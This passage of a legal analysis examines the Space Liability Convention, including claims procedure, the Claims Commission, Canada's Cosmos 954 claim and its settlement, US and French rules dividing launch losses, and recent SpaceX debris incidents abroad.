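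Article VII can produce odd results when there are several launching states. If the owner of the house in D were a citizen of C, Article VII would bar a claim against C for that loss. The text does not make clear whether D could still claim from B, which was also a launching state but has no connection with the owner. Either answer would be hard to justify, since allowing the claim would make compensation depend on which government D approached, and barring it would leave the owner with nothing because of his nationality.

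### Presenting a claim

An injured party cannot claim under the Convention directly. Under Article VIII, the party's state of nationality may claim. If it does not, the state where the damage happened may, and if neither has claimed or announced that it will, the state where the party permanently lives may. This is broader than ordinary diplomatic protection, in which a state takes up only its own nationals' claims, though Pedrazzi expects the difference to have little practical effect. None of the three states has to claim, so a government that needs the launching state's gas or votes can let the matter drop.

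Claims go through diplomatic channels. Under Article IX, a state that has no diplomatic relations with the launching state can ask another state to present the claim, or send it through the UN Secretary-General if it and the launching state are both UN members. Article XI removes the common requirement that victims try the launching state's courts first. They may still sue there, and that is the only route they can take without a government's help. While they are suing, no state can bring a claim under the Convention for the same damage.

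The time limits run roughly as follows.

| Step | Time allowed |
|---|---|
| Present the claim (Article X) | One year from the damage or from identifying the liable state; if the claimant did not know the facts, one year from when it learned them or reasonably should have |
| Revise the amount (Article X) | One year after the full extent of the damage is known |
| Negotiate (Article XIV) | One year from the claimant's notice that it has submitted its documents |
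| Appoint one commission member each (Article XV) | Two months from the request for a commission |
| Agree on the chair (Article XV) | Four months from the request, after which the UN Secretary-General can be asked to choose one within two more |
| Decide the claim (Article XIX) | One year from the commission's establishment, unless it needs longer |

If D used all the time available and B refused to settle, D could wait about three and a half years for a decision on the house. That is slow given that the parties promised "prompt payment" in the preamble, but many national courts would take as long to decide a contested claim against a foreign government.

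### How much the launching state owes

The negotiators disagreed about which law should determine the amount of compensation. The launching state's law would have let the defendant's own legislature decide what foreign lives and houses were worth, while the law of the place where the damage occurred would have bound a launching state in advance to the rules of every country beneath its satellites. Article XII instead measures compensation by "international law and the principles of justice and equity", without referring to either state's law, and aims to restore the victim to the position that would have existed without the damage.

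As Pedrazzi notes, this is close to the remedy for a wrongful act, even though the launching state may have done nothing wrong. It probably rules out punitive damages, since they would leave the victim better off than before. D can claim the cost of an equivalent house and the owner's medical bills, but not an extra sum to punish B.

Some delegations also wanted to limit the compensation owed for each space accident. Treaties on aviation and nuclear power already limited what operators had to pay, and a similar limit would have let governments know their greatest possible loss. The Convention sets no limit, so a launching state could owe an enormous sum if a reactor from one of its satellites contaminated a capital city. Private insurers do not usually sell unlimited cover, so unlimited liability relies heavily on the liable party being a state.

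Two smaller provisions concern what the victim's government receives. Under Article XIII, the launching state pays in the claimant's currency unless the claimant asks for the launching state's own or the two agree on another form of compensation. Article XXI applies to disasters that endanger many lives or seriously disrupt living conditions. If the stricken state asks for rapid help, the parties, and the launching state in particular, must consider sending it but are not required to do so.

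### The Claims Commission

If a year of negotiation fails, either side can require a Claims Commission under Article XIV. Each side appoints one member, and they choose the chair together. A launching state cannot block the commission by refusing to appoint a member, because Article XVI lets the chair decide alone if the other side requests it. Under Article XVII, states facing a claim together appoint one member between them, so they cannot gain extra seats. The commission decides whether the claim is justified and how much the launching state owes, by majority vote if it has three members. The parties split its costs equally unless it decides otherwise.

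Governments argued hardest over whether the commission's decision would bind the parties. The Soviet Union had long refused to let outsiders settle its disputes with other states and would not accept compulsory arbitration here. Several other governments thought a right to compensation was worth little if the state that owed it could ignore the award. Under the compromise in Article XIX, a decision is final and binding only if the parties have agreed to this. Otherwise the commission issues a recommendation, which the parties must "consider in good faith". Canada, Iran, Japan and Sweden abstained when the General Assembly adopted the text, and no state voted against it.

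The Assembly's resolution offered the dissatisfied governments a partial remedy by allowing a state to declare that it will treat commission decisions as binding towards any other state that accepts the same obligation. Austria has made such a declaration, according to a treaty list published by the UK government. This would help Austria in a dispute with another state that had also made the declaration, but a launching state that had not could still treat an award as advisory.

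Pedrazzi considers the settlement of claims the Convention's main flaw, but describes the commission as a reinforced form of conciliation that comes fairly close to arbitration. That seems about right. The commission must give reasons and publish its award, so a state that refused to pay would be publicly refusing to pay a specific sum. Absolute liability also gives the state less to argue about. B could dispute the price of the house or deny that the rocket stage was its own, but it could not defend itself by saying that its engineers had been careful. Nobody knows how much pressure an award would put on a state, because no government had set up a Claims Commission when Pedrazzi wrote in 2008.

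## The Cosmos 954 claim, 1978 to 1981

Canada was the first country to claim compensation from another for damage caused by a falling space object. In January 1978 the Soviet naval satellite Cosmos 954 broke up over Canadian territory and scattered radioactive debris across the north. Canada spent almost C$14 million finding and removing the debris. It claimed C$6 million, relying mainly on the Liability Convention, and received C$3 million.

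### A reactor in low orbit

Cosmos 954 belonged to a series of satellites that tracked foreign warships by radar. They carried nuclear reactors because the radar needed a great deal of power and had to fly only about 250 km up, where the thin air would have dragged down a satellite with large solar panels (Pietkiewicz 2023, *The “Liability Convention” in a Clash with Practice*). When a satellite's mission ended, a rocket motor was supposed to lift the reactor to a height of 750 to 1,000 km, where it would stay for at least 250 years. If the motor failed, the designers relied on the heat of re-entry to destroy the reactor.

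The Soviet Union launched Cosmos 954 on 18 September 1977, and its news agency described the equipment on board as scientific. Controllers lost the satellite on 28 October, and the command to raise the reactor failed. Pietkiewicz suspects a software fault but says the precise cause is still unknown. American trackers expected the satellite to come down by the end of January. The United States asked Moscow about it on 12 and 17 January, then warned its allies, including Canada, on 18 January. The governments kept the news from the public. The Soviet Union gave Canada no warning.

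The satellite entered the atmosphere off Canada's west coast at 11:53 GMT on 24 January 1978. According to the Canadian statement of claim, which Japan's space agency, JAXA, reproduces in *Settlement of Claim between Canada and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1981), Canadian officials put urgent questions about the reactor to the Soviet ambassador that day. He replied that his government had expected the re-entry and had thought some parts might reach the area of the Aleutian Islands, off Alaska. The reactor was designed to burn up completely, so he expected at most "insignificant local pollution". He offered to send specialists, but the Canadians replied that they needed answers to their questions.

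The Soviet embassy took months to answer Canada's questions. On 8 February Canada asked in writing how much fuel the reactor had held, what had shielded it and how wide an area the debris might cover. In its note of 20 February, the embassy said only that it regretted Canada was searching without Soviet specialists. On 21 March it said that the reactor ran on enriched uranium, repeated that the reactor should have destroyed itself, and added that the embassy had no interest in the pieces. Canada asked again in April, and on 31 May the embassy sent details that the Canadians found useful. By then the first and far more expensive phase of the search was over.

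### What the search cost

The search, called Operation Morning Light, began on the day of the crash. Four Hercules transport aircraft with radiation detectors flew most of the early survey at an average height of 300 metres. The detectors kept failing in the cold, and some ground teams found nothing when they landed on frozen lakes where the instruments had indicated debris. The affected area covered 124,000 square kilometres, about the size of Greece.

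The teams recovered about 65 kg of debris. All but two of the fragments were radioactive, some lethally, and one bore Cyrillic lettering. Very little of this was fuel. *COSMOS 954*, an archived Canadian government page, puts the recovery at about 0.1% of the satellite's power source. A preliminary report from September 1978 concluded that the reactor had burned up and that its dust, in grains less than a millimetre across, had washed away with the spring meltwater.

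The statement of claim divides the costs into two phases.

| Phase | Spent (C$) | Claimed (C$) | Share claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| I, 24 January to 20 April 1978 | 12,048,239.11 | 4,414,348.86 | 37% |
| II, 21 April to 15 October 1978 | 1,921,904.55 | 1,626,825.84 | 85% |
| Total | 13,970,143.66 | 6,041,174.70 | 43% |

The Soviet payment of C$3 million therefore came to about 50% of the claim and 21% of the full cost.

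Canada claimed only its incremental costs, those it would not have had without the crash. *Canada claims $4M for satellite hunt* (1979), a report in the New Zealand newspaper Press, listed extra travel, overtime and rented equipment as likely examples, and regular salaries as an exclusion. Canada would have paid its air crews' salaries in January 1978 even if the satellite had not fallen. *Liability for Damage Caused by Space Debris* (1989), a note in the Canadian Yearbook of International Law, attributes the limit to a strict reading of Article XII's aim of restoring the victim's earlier position.

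A less strict reading could have counted those crews' time as a loss, because while they were flying over the tundra they could not do the work for which Canada normally paid them, and that work had some value. The strict reading also favours claimants that hire help over claimants that already employ it. A country without an air force that chartered the same four aircraft could have claimed the whole bill. This probably explains why Canada could claim a much smaller share of its Phase I costs, when its armed forces did much of the flying, than of its Phase II costs.

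Canada left two other items out of its claim. *After the Fall* (Schwartz and Berlin, 1982) estimates that the United States spent $3 million on the search, $2 million of it incremental. The United States never made repayment a condition of its help, so Canada had no US bill to include in the claim. Schwartz and Berlin think Canada could also have asked for interest on its costs from the start, but it reserved interest only on any sum that a Claims Commission might award.

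### Was the land damaged?

Canada did not have to show that anyone in the Soviet Union had been careless, so its case under Article II did not depend on its complaint about the lack of warning. The origin of the debris was also undisputed, because Soviet representatives had confirmed it at a UN meeting in February 1978 and again in the note of 31 May.

Canada still had to show damage. It alleged no injuries or wrecked buildings in its statement of claim, but argued that radioactive debris had made part of its territory unfit for use, and that this amounted to "damage to property" under the Convention. Peter Haanappel, a space lawyer, had already disputed this in 1978. He thought the debris had caused no measurable damage to the environment, and that the Convention could not possibly cover the cost of preventing damage that might never have happened.

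Schwartz and Berlin, who had both trained at Canada's justice department, defend the Canadian argument. They hold that land is damaged when people can no longer use it as they did before, even if it looks the same. They imagine an army on exercise that strays over a border, lays mines and cannot remember where. The neighbouring country sweeps the whole area and finds only a few. The rest of the ground was harmless, but nobody could know it was safe to farm until the sweep was finished, so they think the army's government should pay for the whole sweep. They would say the same if the sweep had found no mines.

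This seems right, as long as the fear is reasonable when the money is spent. It was reasonable in northern Canada, because there were fragments that could kill and people used the land. Schwartz and Berlin mention that people at Baker Lake asked an officer what radiation would do to the caribou, the fish and themselves. Haanappel's point about measurement is even weaker, because tribunals award compensation for losses that nobody can calculate exactly.

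The clean-up also meant that nobody had to calculate the lost value of 124,000 square kilometres of tundra, which would have led to a long dispute. Canada could claim expenses such as overtime and fuel instead, and support them with invoices. It described its search as mitigation, the steps a victim takes to limit its own loss. The statement said that Canada had a legal duty to mitigate, and cited the Article VI defence of gross negligence by the claimant.

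It is harder to decide whether a state can recover money spent before any damage occurs. If a fire spreads from next door into a householder's kitchen, the householder can recover the cost of putting it out. Schwartz and Berlin argue that a householder who digs a trench to keep the fire off the property should recover too, because otherwise the law would reward people for waiting until the house was alight. They would not extend this to standing precautions, such as a permanent team for falling satellites, because nobody could fairly divide the cost among the launching states. As support they cite a 1972 US Senate staff report, which excluded remote damage and some psychological injury from the Convention but did not exclude preventive costs. This is weak evidence, since the staff may not have considered those costs. But Canada's claim hardly depended on the argument, because its land was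 already contaminated when most of the work began.

The Soviet Union's best argument was against the amount Canada claimed. In its note of 31 May, it said that external radiation would generally be safe for the population and that it would have called off such a search at once on Soviet soil. A commission that believed this might have refused to award the costs of the later months, but that would have saved the Soviet Union at most C$1.6 million, the whole of the Phase II claim. The Soviet Union had also taken four months to describe its reactor, which weakened any complaint that Canada had searched too much.

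Canada did not claim for anxiety as a form of damage. It could have done so, because the Convention covers "impairment of health", which several Western lawyers read as including mental suffering. The omission lost Canada little, since mild worry spread over a whole region is difficult to value and the costs of the search would have been the same.

### Trespass without damage

Canada argued in paragraph 21 of its statement that the satellite's arrival violated Canadian sovereignty by "the mere fact of the trespass". If that were correct, a state could bring a claim even when a harmless piece of metal landed on its territory.

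Schwartz and Berlin call this argument extremely weak, even though they support the rest of the claim. In Trail Smelter, the leading case on cross-border pollution, the tribunal held Canada liable for fumes from a smelter in British Columbia, but it relied on the injury they had caused to crops in Washington State. In the 1957 Lake Lanoux arbitration, over a river shared by France and Spain, the tribunal accepted that an upstream state may alter the water unless it seriously injures the state below. Australia and New Zealand had made an argument closer to Canada's when they sued France over fallout from its nuclear tests in the Pacific, but the International Court of Justice ended those cases in 1974 without ruling on the argument.

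In one precedent, Canada did receive money without having suffered a financial loss. An American patrol ship had sunk the I'm Alone, a Canadian-registered vessel that was smuggling liquor, and in 1935 the commissioners recommended an apology and $25,000 for Canada, although the vessel's real owners were almost all Americans. But that sinking was deliberate, and nobody suggested that the Soviet Union had meant its reactor to fall on Canada.

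Governments had also had many chances to make such a claim. Schwartz and Berlin quote a 1979 newspaper count of at least 45 earlier cases in which one country's rocket or satellite debris turned up in another. The only casualty was a cow in Cuba. Students in Havana protested with cattle outside the American embassy, but the newspaper mentioned no formal claim by Cuba. A state may keep quiet even when it thinks it has a right to complain, but silence in so many cases makes it harder to believe that states regarded every landing as a wrong.

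Schwartz and Berlin also suggest that countries that expose each other to similar risks might as well bear their own small losses, because the claims would cancel out over time. That reasoning fits the United States and the Soviet Union much better than Canada, which was not flying reactors over Soviet territory.

Canada also made a narrower version of the argument, that the debris had interfered with its sovereign right to determine what happens on its territory. If scientists disagree about how dangerous a dose of radiation is, the government of the people exposed should decide whether to accept the risk. Schwartz and Berlin find this convincing under general international law but think the Convention ruled it out, because its definition of damage covers only people and property.

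Canada claimed only the cost of the search, so the amount would have been the same under either argument. The trespass argument could have mattered only if a commission had rejected the argument about damaged land.

### Paragraph 22

Canada made its most ambitious argument in paragraph 22. It said that absolute liability applies to "fields of activities having in common a high degree of risk", and that the rule had become a general principle of international law because numerous treaties repeat it. Such a principle would bind even states that had never signed a treaty on the subject. This is the only one of Canada's arguments that could make a state liable, without proof of fault, for damage unconnected with spaceflight.

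The evidence that such a rule existed independently of the treaties was poor. The treaties show that governments were willing to accept liability without fault for particular activities, after negotiating who would pay and under what conditions. They could just as easily mean that governments thought no such rule existed until they wrote it down. The Liability Convention was also well short of universal membership. Christol (1980), in *International Liability for Damage Caused by Space Objects*, counted about 60 parties besides the United States and the Soviet Union.

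The case was stronger for falling satellites alone. Schwartz and Berlin believe that if the American Skylab station had damaged a country outside the space treaties, the United States would have owed it compensation. Skylab came down over the Indian Ocean and Australia in July 1979, while the Canadian claim was pending. NASA's general counsel had said beforehand that a claimant would only have to show that Skylab caused the damage. Nobody filed a claim, and he may only have been describing the United States' obligations as a party to the Convention. Still, both main space powers were then dealing with possible damage from falling objects, and the United States publicly accepted that fault did not matter.

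None of this establishes a principle of absolute liability for every high-risk activity. Canada did not need one, because it and the Soviet Union were both parties to the Convention, and states have since been reluctant to accept such a principle outside particular treaties.

Schwartz and Berlin think the Soviet Union would have made the same objection to the arguments based on sovereignty and on paragraph 22, that the Convention contained all the rules on damage by space objects. States had spent years negotiating it, and they would have gained little if a claimant could take its advantages and then rely on vaguer law for the rest. Article XI also prevents a state from claiming under the Convention while it pursues a claim for the same damage under another treaty. A 1976 textbook by Soviet lawyers went further and rejected any use in space law of custom from other fields.

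The objection seems sound on whether a state is liable, but less so on how much it owes. Article XII refers to international law and to "justice and equity" in setting the amount, so Canada could legitimately use general principles at that stage to justify recovering the cost of mitigation.

### From the claim to the protocol

Canada made its formal claim on 23 January 1979 in Note FLA-268, which is reprinted with the other diplomatic notes in *Canada* (1979), in the journal International Legal Materials. Christol cites a Canadian communiqué of the same date, and Press reported the claim on 25 January. Schwartz and Berlin give the date as 23 March in their main text but 23 January in a footnote. The confusion may come from a second note, No. 813 of 15 March, in which Canada listed its Phase II costs and said they were lower than it had first stated.

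The difference matters because the Convention sets a one-year limit for claims. Canada knew whose satellite it was on 24 January 1978, so a claim on 23 January 1979 was just in time, while one on 23 March would have been two months late.

The documented Soviet response to the claim is brief. In a note of 2 May 1979, the Soviet government called the re-entry an "unintentional emergency landing" and referred to the treaty provisions under which states help stranded astronauts and return fallen space objects. Schwartz and Berlin suspect an allusion to the old rule that a ship in distress may take shelter in a foreign port. If so, the analogy was poor, because the rule protects a ship that its owners want to save, and the Soviet Union had hoped that its satellite would burn up. Arguably, a captain who takes shelter under the rule must also pay for any damage his ship does to the port. The Canadians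 evidently did not consider the note a substantial answer, since they told Christol in October that they were still waiting for one.

The two governments held three rounds of talks, in February, June and November 1980. By the second round the one-year negotiation period had expired, even counting from the note of March 1979, so Canada could have demanded a Claims Commission, but it kept negotiating. A commission could have given Canada a reasoned, though probably not binding, decision on contamination and mitigation.

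Canada's ambassador and a Soviet deputy foreign minister signed the settlement protocol in Moscow on 2 April 1981. The protocol, which the Government of Canada (1981) published in its treaty series, has three short articles. The Soviet Union would pay C$3 million, Canada would accept the payment "in full and final settlement of all matters connected with the disintegration", and the agreement would take effect at once. The protocol does not mention the Liability Convention or state that the Soviet Union was liable.

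Canada also gave up the right it had reserved in 1979 to claim again for damage that nobody had yet identified. Because the settlement was "full and final", Canada would have paid for the removal if someone had later found a dangerous fragment in a riverbed.

No one can tell from the round sum which arguments succeeded. The Soviet Union might have accepted the whole legal case and disputed only the costs claimed, or rejected the case and paid to end the dispute. The Canadian Yearbook note lists earlier lump-sum settlements, politics and whether to prolong the talks among the considerations, and warns against treating the half payment as proof that the Convention compensates victims badly. That warning is fair, though the payment was still C$3.04 million less than Canada's own strict measure of its loss.

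Pietkiewicz is much harsher, arguing that the two states settled the matter by diplomacy and that the Convention's provisions are "dead", because the protocol gives no legal basis and no commission ever met. The protocol is indeed not a ruling on any of those provisions, but diplomacy and negotiation are the Convention's own first steps, and the two governments took them. Settling a lawsuit before trial does not show that the law was irrelevant. Without Article II, the Soviet Union could have insisted that Canada first prove that Soviet engineers had made a mistake, which Canada had almost no means of doing.

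The prospect of paying does not seem to have changed Soviet behaviour much. After the crash the designers added a system to push the core out of the reactor so that it would break into fine particles on re-entry, a change Pietkiewicz attributes to the accident and the international scandal. The Soviet Union resumed launching the reactor satellites in April 1980, during the talks, and continued until 1988. In the winter of 1982 to 1983 another, Cosmos 1402, failed to reach its storage orbit, but the new system worked and the remains came down over the Atlantic. A bill of C$3 million was small beside the cost of a naval surveillance programme, so embarrassment probably influenced the designers more than liability did.

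Cosmos 954 was a Soviet state satellite, built for the navy and launched from Soviet territory. Canada therefore did not have to work out which of several countries was the launching state. The claim also did not test whether a government would pay for damage caused by a private company's satellite.

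## Private launches since 1984: licences, insurance and falling debris

When a private rocket causes damage, the launching state still owes the compensation, and its national law determines whether it can recover the money from the company. The United States and France both make the company cover part of the compensation, but taxpayers in both countries would bear most of a large loss.

### How the United States divides a loss

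Under the Commercial Space Launch Act of 1984, anyone who launches from the United States, and any American who launches from abroad, needs a licence from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). According to the Congressional Research Service's *Commercial Space Launch and Reentry Regulations* (2025), the agency reviews the safety of the flight, the payload, the environmental effects and any conflict with national security or the country's international obligations. The FAA can suspend or revoke a licence and impose fines of up to $100,000 per violation, with each further day counting as a new violation. In 1988 Congress added rules on who pays for an accident, partly because of American obligations under the two space treaties. The rules divide a loss into three layers.

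The U.S. Code's *National and Commercial Space Programs* requires a licensee to insure against the "maximum probable loss" or show that it could pay that amount itself. The FAA sets the amount for each type of flight. The law caps the requirement at $500 million for claims by third parties and $100 million for damage to government property, or at the most the world market will insure at reasonable cost, if that is less. The policy must also protect the U.S. government, at no cost to the government. If a foreign state claims under the Convention, the licensee's insurer should therefore pay before the Treasury does.

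The FAA's calculation of "maximum probable loss" leaves out the least likely accidents. Under *Financial Responsibility for Licensed and Permitted Activities*, part of the federal regulations in the eCFR, it counts only third-party losses with a probability of at least one in ten million. The resulting insurance requirements vary widely. The FAA's *Commercial Space Transportation License* (2024), which covered SpaceX flights from the Kennedy Space Center until March 2026, required $53 million of cover for an ordinary Starlink launch and $500 million for one Falcon Heavy mission.

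SpaceX's *S-1/A* (2026), the prospectus for its share offering, reports 170 launches in 2025. If the FAA's estimates are right, damage caused by a company launching at that rate would exceed its required insurance cover less than once in 58,000 years. Nobody can check these estimates against experience, because the agency licensed only about 676 launches and re-entries between 1989 and 2023. An FAA advisory committee has nevertheless recommended changing the probability threshold for setting cover to one in a million, which would reduce the insurance that companies must buy.

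The federal government provides the second layer, covering successful claims above the required insurance, up to $1.5 billion in 1989 dollars. *Commercial Space Launches* (2012), a report by the GAO, Congress's audit office, put the adjusted figure at about $2.7 billion. At 2026 prices it would be roughly $4 billion. The government will not pay for a licensee's wilful misconduct. The statute, reproduced in PolicyRisk's *Paying Claims Exceeding Liability Insurance and Financial Responsibility Requirements*, covers only licences for which the FAA receives a complete application by 30 September 2028. The previous deadline was September 2025, and SpaceNews reported that Congress extended it in a defence authorisation act.

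People in the industry call this layer indemnification, but payment is less certain than the word implies. If a court finds that claims may exceed the insurance, the President has 90 days to send Congress a compensation plan, and the Senate must consider it within another 60 days. The fast procedure guarantees a debate, but Ground Based Space Matters' *U.S. Space Launch and Reentry “Indemnification”* (2018), a space law blog post, points out that Congress can still refuse the money.

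A foreign state's rights do not depend on that vote, because its claim under the Convention is against the United States itself, while the second layer covers claims against the company and its partners. If Congress rejected the plan, the United States would still owe the foreign state compensation, and would probably have a dispute with the company over who should pay it.

Above the second layer, the company again seems to owe any excess for which it is legally liable, although the regulations are awkwardly worded. They give it "ultimate responsibility" for losses that its launch causes the United States, with exceptions that include claims payable from the second layer and claims above that layer for which the company has no legal liability. The United States owes the foreign state whether or not the company can pay.

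For an orbital launch, the required insurance also generally ends 30 days after the payload separates. Under the eCFR's *United States payment of excess third-party liability claims*, the government then pays claims from the first dollar, again if Congress approves. The Convention has no such time limit. In July 2022, parts of a SpaceX Dragon spacecraft landed on sheep farms in New South Wales, about 14 months after its crew had returned to Earth. The required insurance would have lapsed more than a year before the debris fell, so it would not have covered a death.

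### One loss under American and French law

France's space operations law of 2008 requires an operator to compensate victims for damage on the ground or to aircraft, even without proof of fault. If France has to compensate another state under the space treaties, it can recover the money from the operator, less anything it has already received from the operator's insurance. For an authorised operation, the authorisation caps this recovery at an amount between €50 million and €70 million. The cap does not apply if the operator caused the damage intentionally. France waives recovery if someone attacked a space object to harm the state's interests.

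Britain's Outer Space Act of 1986 was harsher, originally requiring operators to indemnify the government without limit. Satellite companies complained that they could not insure against unlimited liability. Parliament introduced limits in 2015.

To compare the American and French rules, suppose an upper stage from a commercial launch falls on a foreign refinery twelve days after lift-off and causes damage of 400 million dollars or euros. The American company carried the $53 million of insurance required for a Starlink launch, and the French authorisation set a ceiling of €60 million. Nobody acted intentionally, and Congress approves the compensation plan. The second row of the table shows a loss of 5 billion, with the American government's layer of cover above the company's insurance at $4 billion.

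| Loss (millions) | US insurer | US government | US company | French operator and insurer | French government |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 53 | 347 | 0 | 60 | 340 |
| 5,000 | 53 | 4,000 | 947 | 60 | 4,940 |

For the smaller loss, the two systems give almost the same result. The French government recovers 15% of what it pays, and the American insurer covers 13%. The refinery's government receives the full amount from either state.

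For the larger loss, France pays everything above its ceiling, while the American company may have to pay another $947 million. SpaceX could probably pay that, since it had almost $16 billion in cash at the end of March 2026, but a small launch company would go bankrupt and leave the government with the debt. For most companies, the third layer is therefore worth much less than it appears.

These rules cost launch companies little in an ordinary year. Occupational Health & Safety's *Commercial Space Launch Indemnification Outdated* (2012), a summary of the GAO report, puts the average required cover at about $99 million and the premium at about 1% of that, so insuring an average launch would have cost about $1 million. No claim had reached the federal layer by then, and GAO thought insurers could take over some of it. The companies warned that ending the federal layer could raise launch prices,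 and China, France and Russia were offering unlimited government cover. Competition for launches gives governments a reason to keep much of the risk, even if they would like their companies to carry more.

### A collision between a private and a state satellite

On 10 February 2009, the American communications satellite Iridium 33 collided with Cosmos 2251, a dead Russian military satellite, almost 800 km above Siberia. Iridium, a private company, was still using its satellite. The collision destroyed both and produced around 2,000 pieces of debris large enough to track.

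Iridium lost a satellite worth millions of dollars and replaced it with a spare already in orbit. Neither the United States nor Russia is known to have claimed compensation from the other, and each would have had difficulty proving fault. The United States could have complained that Russia left a dead satellite in a busy orbit. But Russia had launched it in 1993, when hardly anyone expected operators to remove old satellites, and the satellite could no longer steer. Russia could have replied that Iridium 33 was able to move out of the way and did not. But Iridium had received no specific warning, and a public forecast predicted that the satellites would miss each other by 584 metres, which was routine for Iridium's fleet.

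A Russian Proton rocket had carried Iridium 33 into orbit in 1997, so Russia was arguably a launching state of both satellites. If debris from the collision fell on a third country, that country could claim against Russia as a launching state of either satellite, but it could recover its losses only once. The United States would also be liable, because the American company had procured Iridium 33's launch.

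### The house in Florida

On 8 March 2024, a piece of metal weighing about 700 grams went through the roof and two floors of Alejandro Otero's house in Naples, Florida, while his son was at home. It came from a pallet of old batteries that the International Space Station had released three years earlier. NASA owned the piece and had expected the whole load to burn up.

The family asked NASA for more than $80,000. Article VII of the Convention barred them from using it against their own country, so they filed under the Federal Tort Claims Act, the American statute for injuries caused by federal employees. That statute generally requires proof of negligence. A Canadian family with the same hole in its roof would not have had to prove negligence, but its government would have had to be willing to bring the claim. The Oteros' lawyer asked NASA to treat them as generously as the United States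 would have had to treat foreigners. Neither side appears to have announced an outcome.

Private launch operators must have insurance, which may help Americans whose property is damaged by a rocket. An early Starship test sprayed dust and debris over Port Isabel, Texas, breaking windows and damaging cars. The law firm Taft predicted in a note, *SpaceX's Starship Explosion Shows the Need for Robust Commercial Space Insurance*, that the required insurance would compensate residents, but the note does not show that anybody was paid.

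### SpaceX debris abroad in 2024 and 2025

The objects in the table all belonged to SpaceX, and the United States was a launching state for each flight.

| Place and date | What fell | Who asked for what | Known result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saskatchewan, Canada, found April 2024 | Parts of a Dragon spacecraft from a private crewed mission | SpaceX asked farmers for the debris | SpaceX staff collected it; farmer Barry Sawchuk said the company paid him |
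| Near Poznań, Poland, 19 February 2025 | Tanks and other parts of a Falcon 9 upper stage | Polish authorities investigated and sought information | No public claim against the United States |
| Turks and Caicos Islands, January 2025 | Pieces of a Starship that broke up in flight | Britain later asked Washington to reconsider the route or timing of another test | The FAA enlarged the hazard area and let the test go ahead |
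| Tamaulipas, Mexico, June 2025 | Debris from a Starship that exploded on a test stand in Texas | President Claudia Sheinbaum threatened legal action; SpaceX asked Mexico to help it recover debris | No public claim against the United States |

Sawchuk did not disclose how much he received, but said some of the money would go to a local ice rink. It is unclear whether SpaceX was compensating him for damage, buying the debris or thanking him for his trouble. Canada could have brought a claim, but the debris had landed in a field and caused little damage.

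The Polish case was legally simple. The stage had failed to make its planned deorbit burn, one tank landed beside a warehouse, and nobody was hurt. Poland would not have had to prove that SpaceX had mishandled the stage. The stage fell 18 days after launch, so the required insurance was still in force. Most of the political trouble was domestic. Ministers complained that the Polish space agency had not passed on a warning properly, and the agency's head lost his job.

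The FAA received one report of minor damage to a vehicle in the Turks and Caicos Islands. The islands are British territory, so Britain would have had to present any claim. Britain was more concerned about the next flight than about the damaged vehicle, especially after a second Starship broke up over the region in March. Its request to Washington in May was about preventing harm, which a compensation treaty cannot require.

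Mexico's complaint might have raised the harder question of whether the Convention covers a rocket that explodes during a ground test. The Convention counts an attempted launch as a launch, but the Starship that exploded on 18 June was on a stand for an engine test. The United States could have argued that nobody was trying to launch it yet, so the Convention did not apply. Mexico could have answered that preparing a rocket for flight is part of launching it. The American argument seems to fit the Convention's wording better, but it would make the victim's rights depend on whether a rocket exploded during a test or a few seconds after ignition for flight. Mexico would also have had to show damage to people or property, not only to beaches or wildlife.

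Starship had more problems in 2026. SpaceX reports in its prospectus that several tests, including the twelfth, led to FAA mishap determinations and investigations, and that the rocket could not fly again until the agency was satisfied about public safety. The company describes such investigations as a business risk because they delay launches.

### Why there have been so few claims

No government is known to have presented a formal claim under the Liability Convention since Canada did in 1979, although debris has landed in other countries many times and governments have sometimes mentioned their treaty rights.

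The main reason is probably that serious damage has been rare. SpaceX launched 406 times from 2023 to 2025, and the best-documented foreign incidents involved farmland, a warehouse yard, a vehicle and a beach. Officials take months to prepare a diplomatic claim, and no foreign ministry would do that for a dented car if the owner could get compensation from the company.

Quiet settlement accounts for some of the rest. The payment in Saskatchewan is the clearest example, though it may not have been compensation. A company has good reasons to settle small losses quickly, because it wants its hardware back and needs governments to tolerate its next launch. Absolute liability may be another reason, though no public evidence shows that SpaceX paid anyone because of it.

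Deterrence is the weakest explanation. An insurance premium of about $1 million is small beside the cost of a launch, and taxpayers bear most of a very large loss. Two Starships broke up over the Caribbean within seven weeks. SpaceX probably worries much more about the FAA grounding its rockets than it would about a claim from Britain. Liability may have had an indirect effect, because a government that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to inspect rockets before they fly. But the United States would presumably have regulated rockets anyway to protect people in Florida and Texas.

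The record is too thin to choose between these explanations with much confidence. States do not have to publish their claims, and private settlements are often confidential, so an unknown number of cases may have ended in a diplomatic note or a payment that was never made public. There is also no comparable period of private spaceflight without the Convention. The largest gap is that no private space object is known to have killed anyone or destroyed a whole building in another country, so nobody knows whether a government would promptly pay a few hundred million dollars for a company's accident, or whether Congress would approve the federal share.

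### When software steers the satellite

Starlink satellites already use automated software to avoid collisions. In December 2021, China told the UN that its space station had moved out of the way of Starlink satellites twice that year. It said that the satellite in the second encounter kept manoeuvring and that China did not know the strategy behind its manoeuvres. China reminded other states that Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty made them responsible for private space activities. The United States replied that there had been no significant risk of collision. Nothing was damaged, so China had no claim for compensation.

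If AI software brings an old satellite down at the wrong moment and a fuel tank lands on a house in another country, the launching state pays for the house, just as it would if an engineer had chosen the moment. Li's worry that autonomous decisions disrupt the usual chain of causation therefore doesn't affect who pays in this case.

In orbit, the outcome of a claim could depend on the program's decision. Suppose two satellites detect that they are on course to collide, each moves to avoid the other, and they collide in their new positions. Each manoeuvre may have been sensible given the information the program had. A claimant would want to know what risk of collision triggered the other satellite's manoeuvre, whether its operator had tested the software against satellites that also move, and whether the operator had shared the planned path. The other operator holds most of that evidence,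 and the Convention does not require it to hand over its logs. If the claimant cannot prove that a person made a careless choice at some point, its own side bears the loss.

If faulty guidance software sends a rocket into a foreign town, passing the cost to the software supplier can be difficult even after the state has paid, and the supplier might pay nothing. American launch rules count suppliers of goods and services as contractors, so the supplier benefits from the launch company's insurance, and the insurer must normally give up its right to recover the payment from the supplier. The participants also waive claims against one another for their own losses.

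These rules would probably not apply to a collision two years after launch, because an FAA licence covers the launch and re-entry but not the years in between. If the satellite's operator was at fault, the United States would owe compensation and would need another basis in American law to recover it. French law covers that period by requiring authorisation to control a satellite in orbit, and it lets the state recover compensation from the operator, up to the ceiling.

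## State or company: who bears liability without fault outside space law

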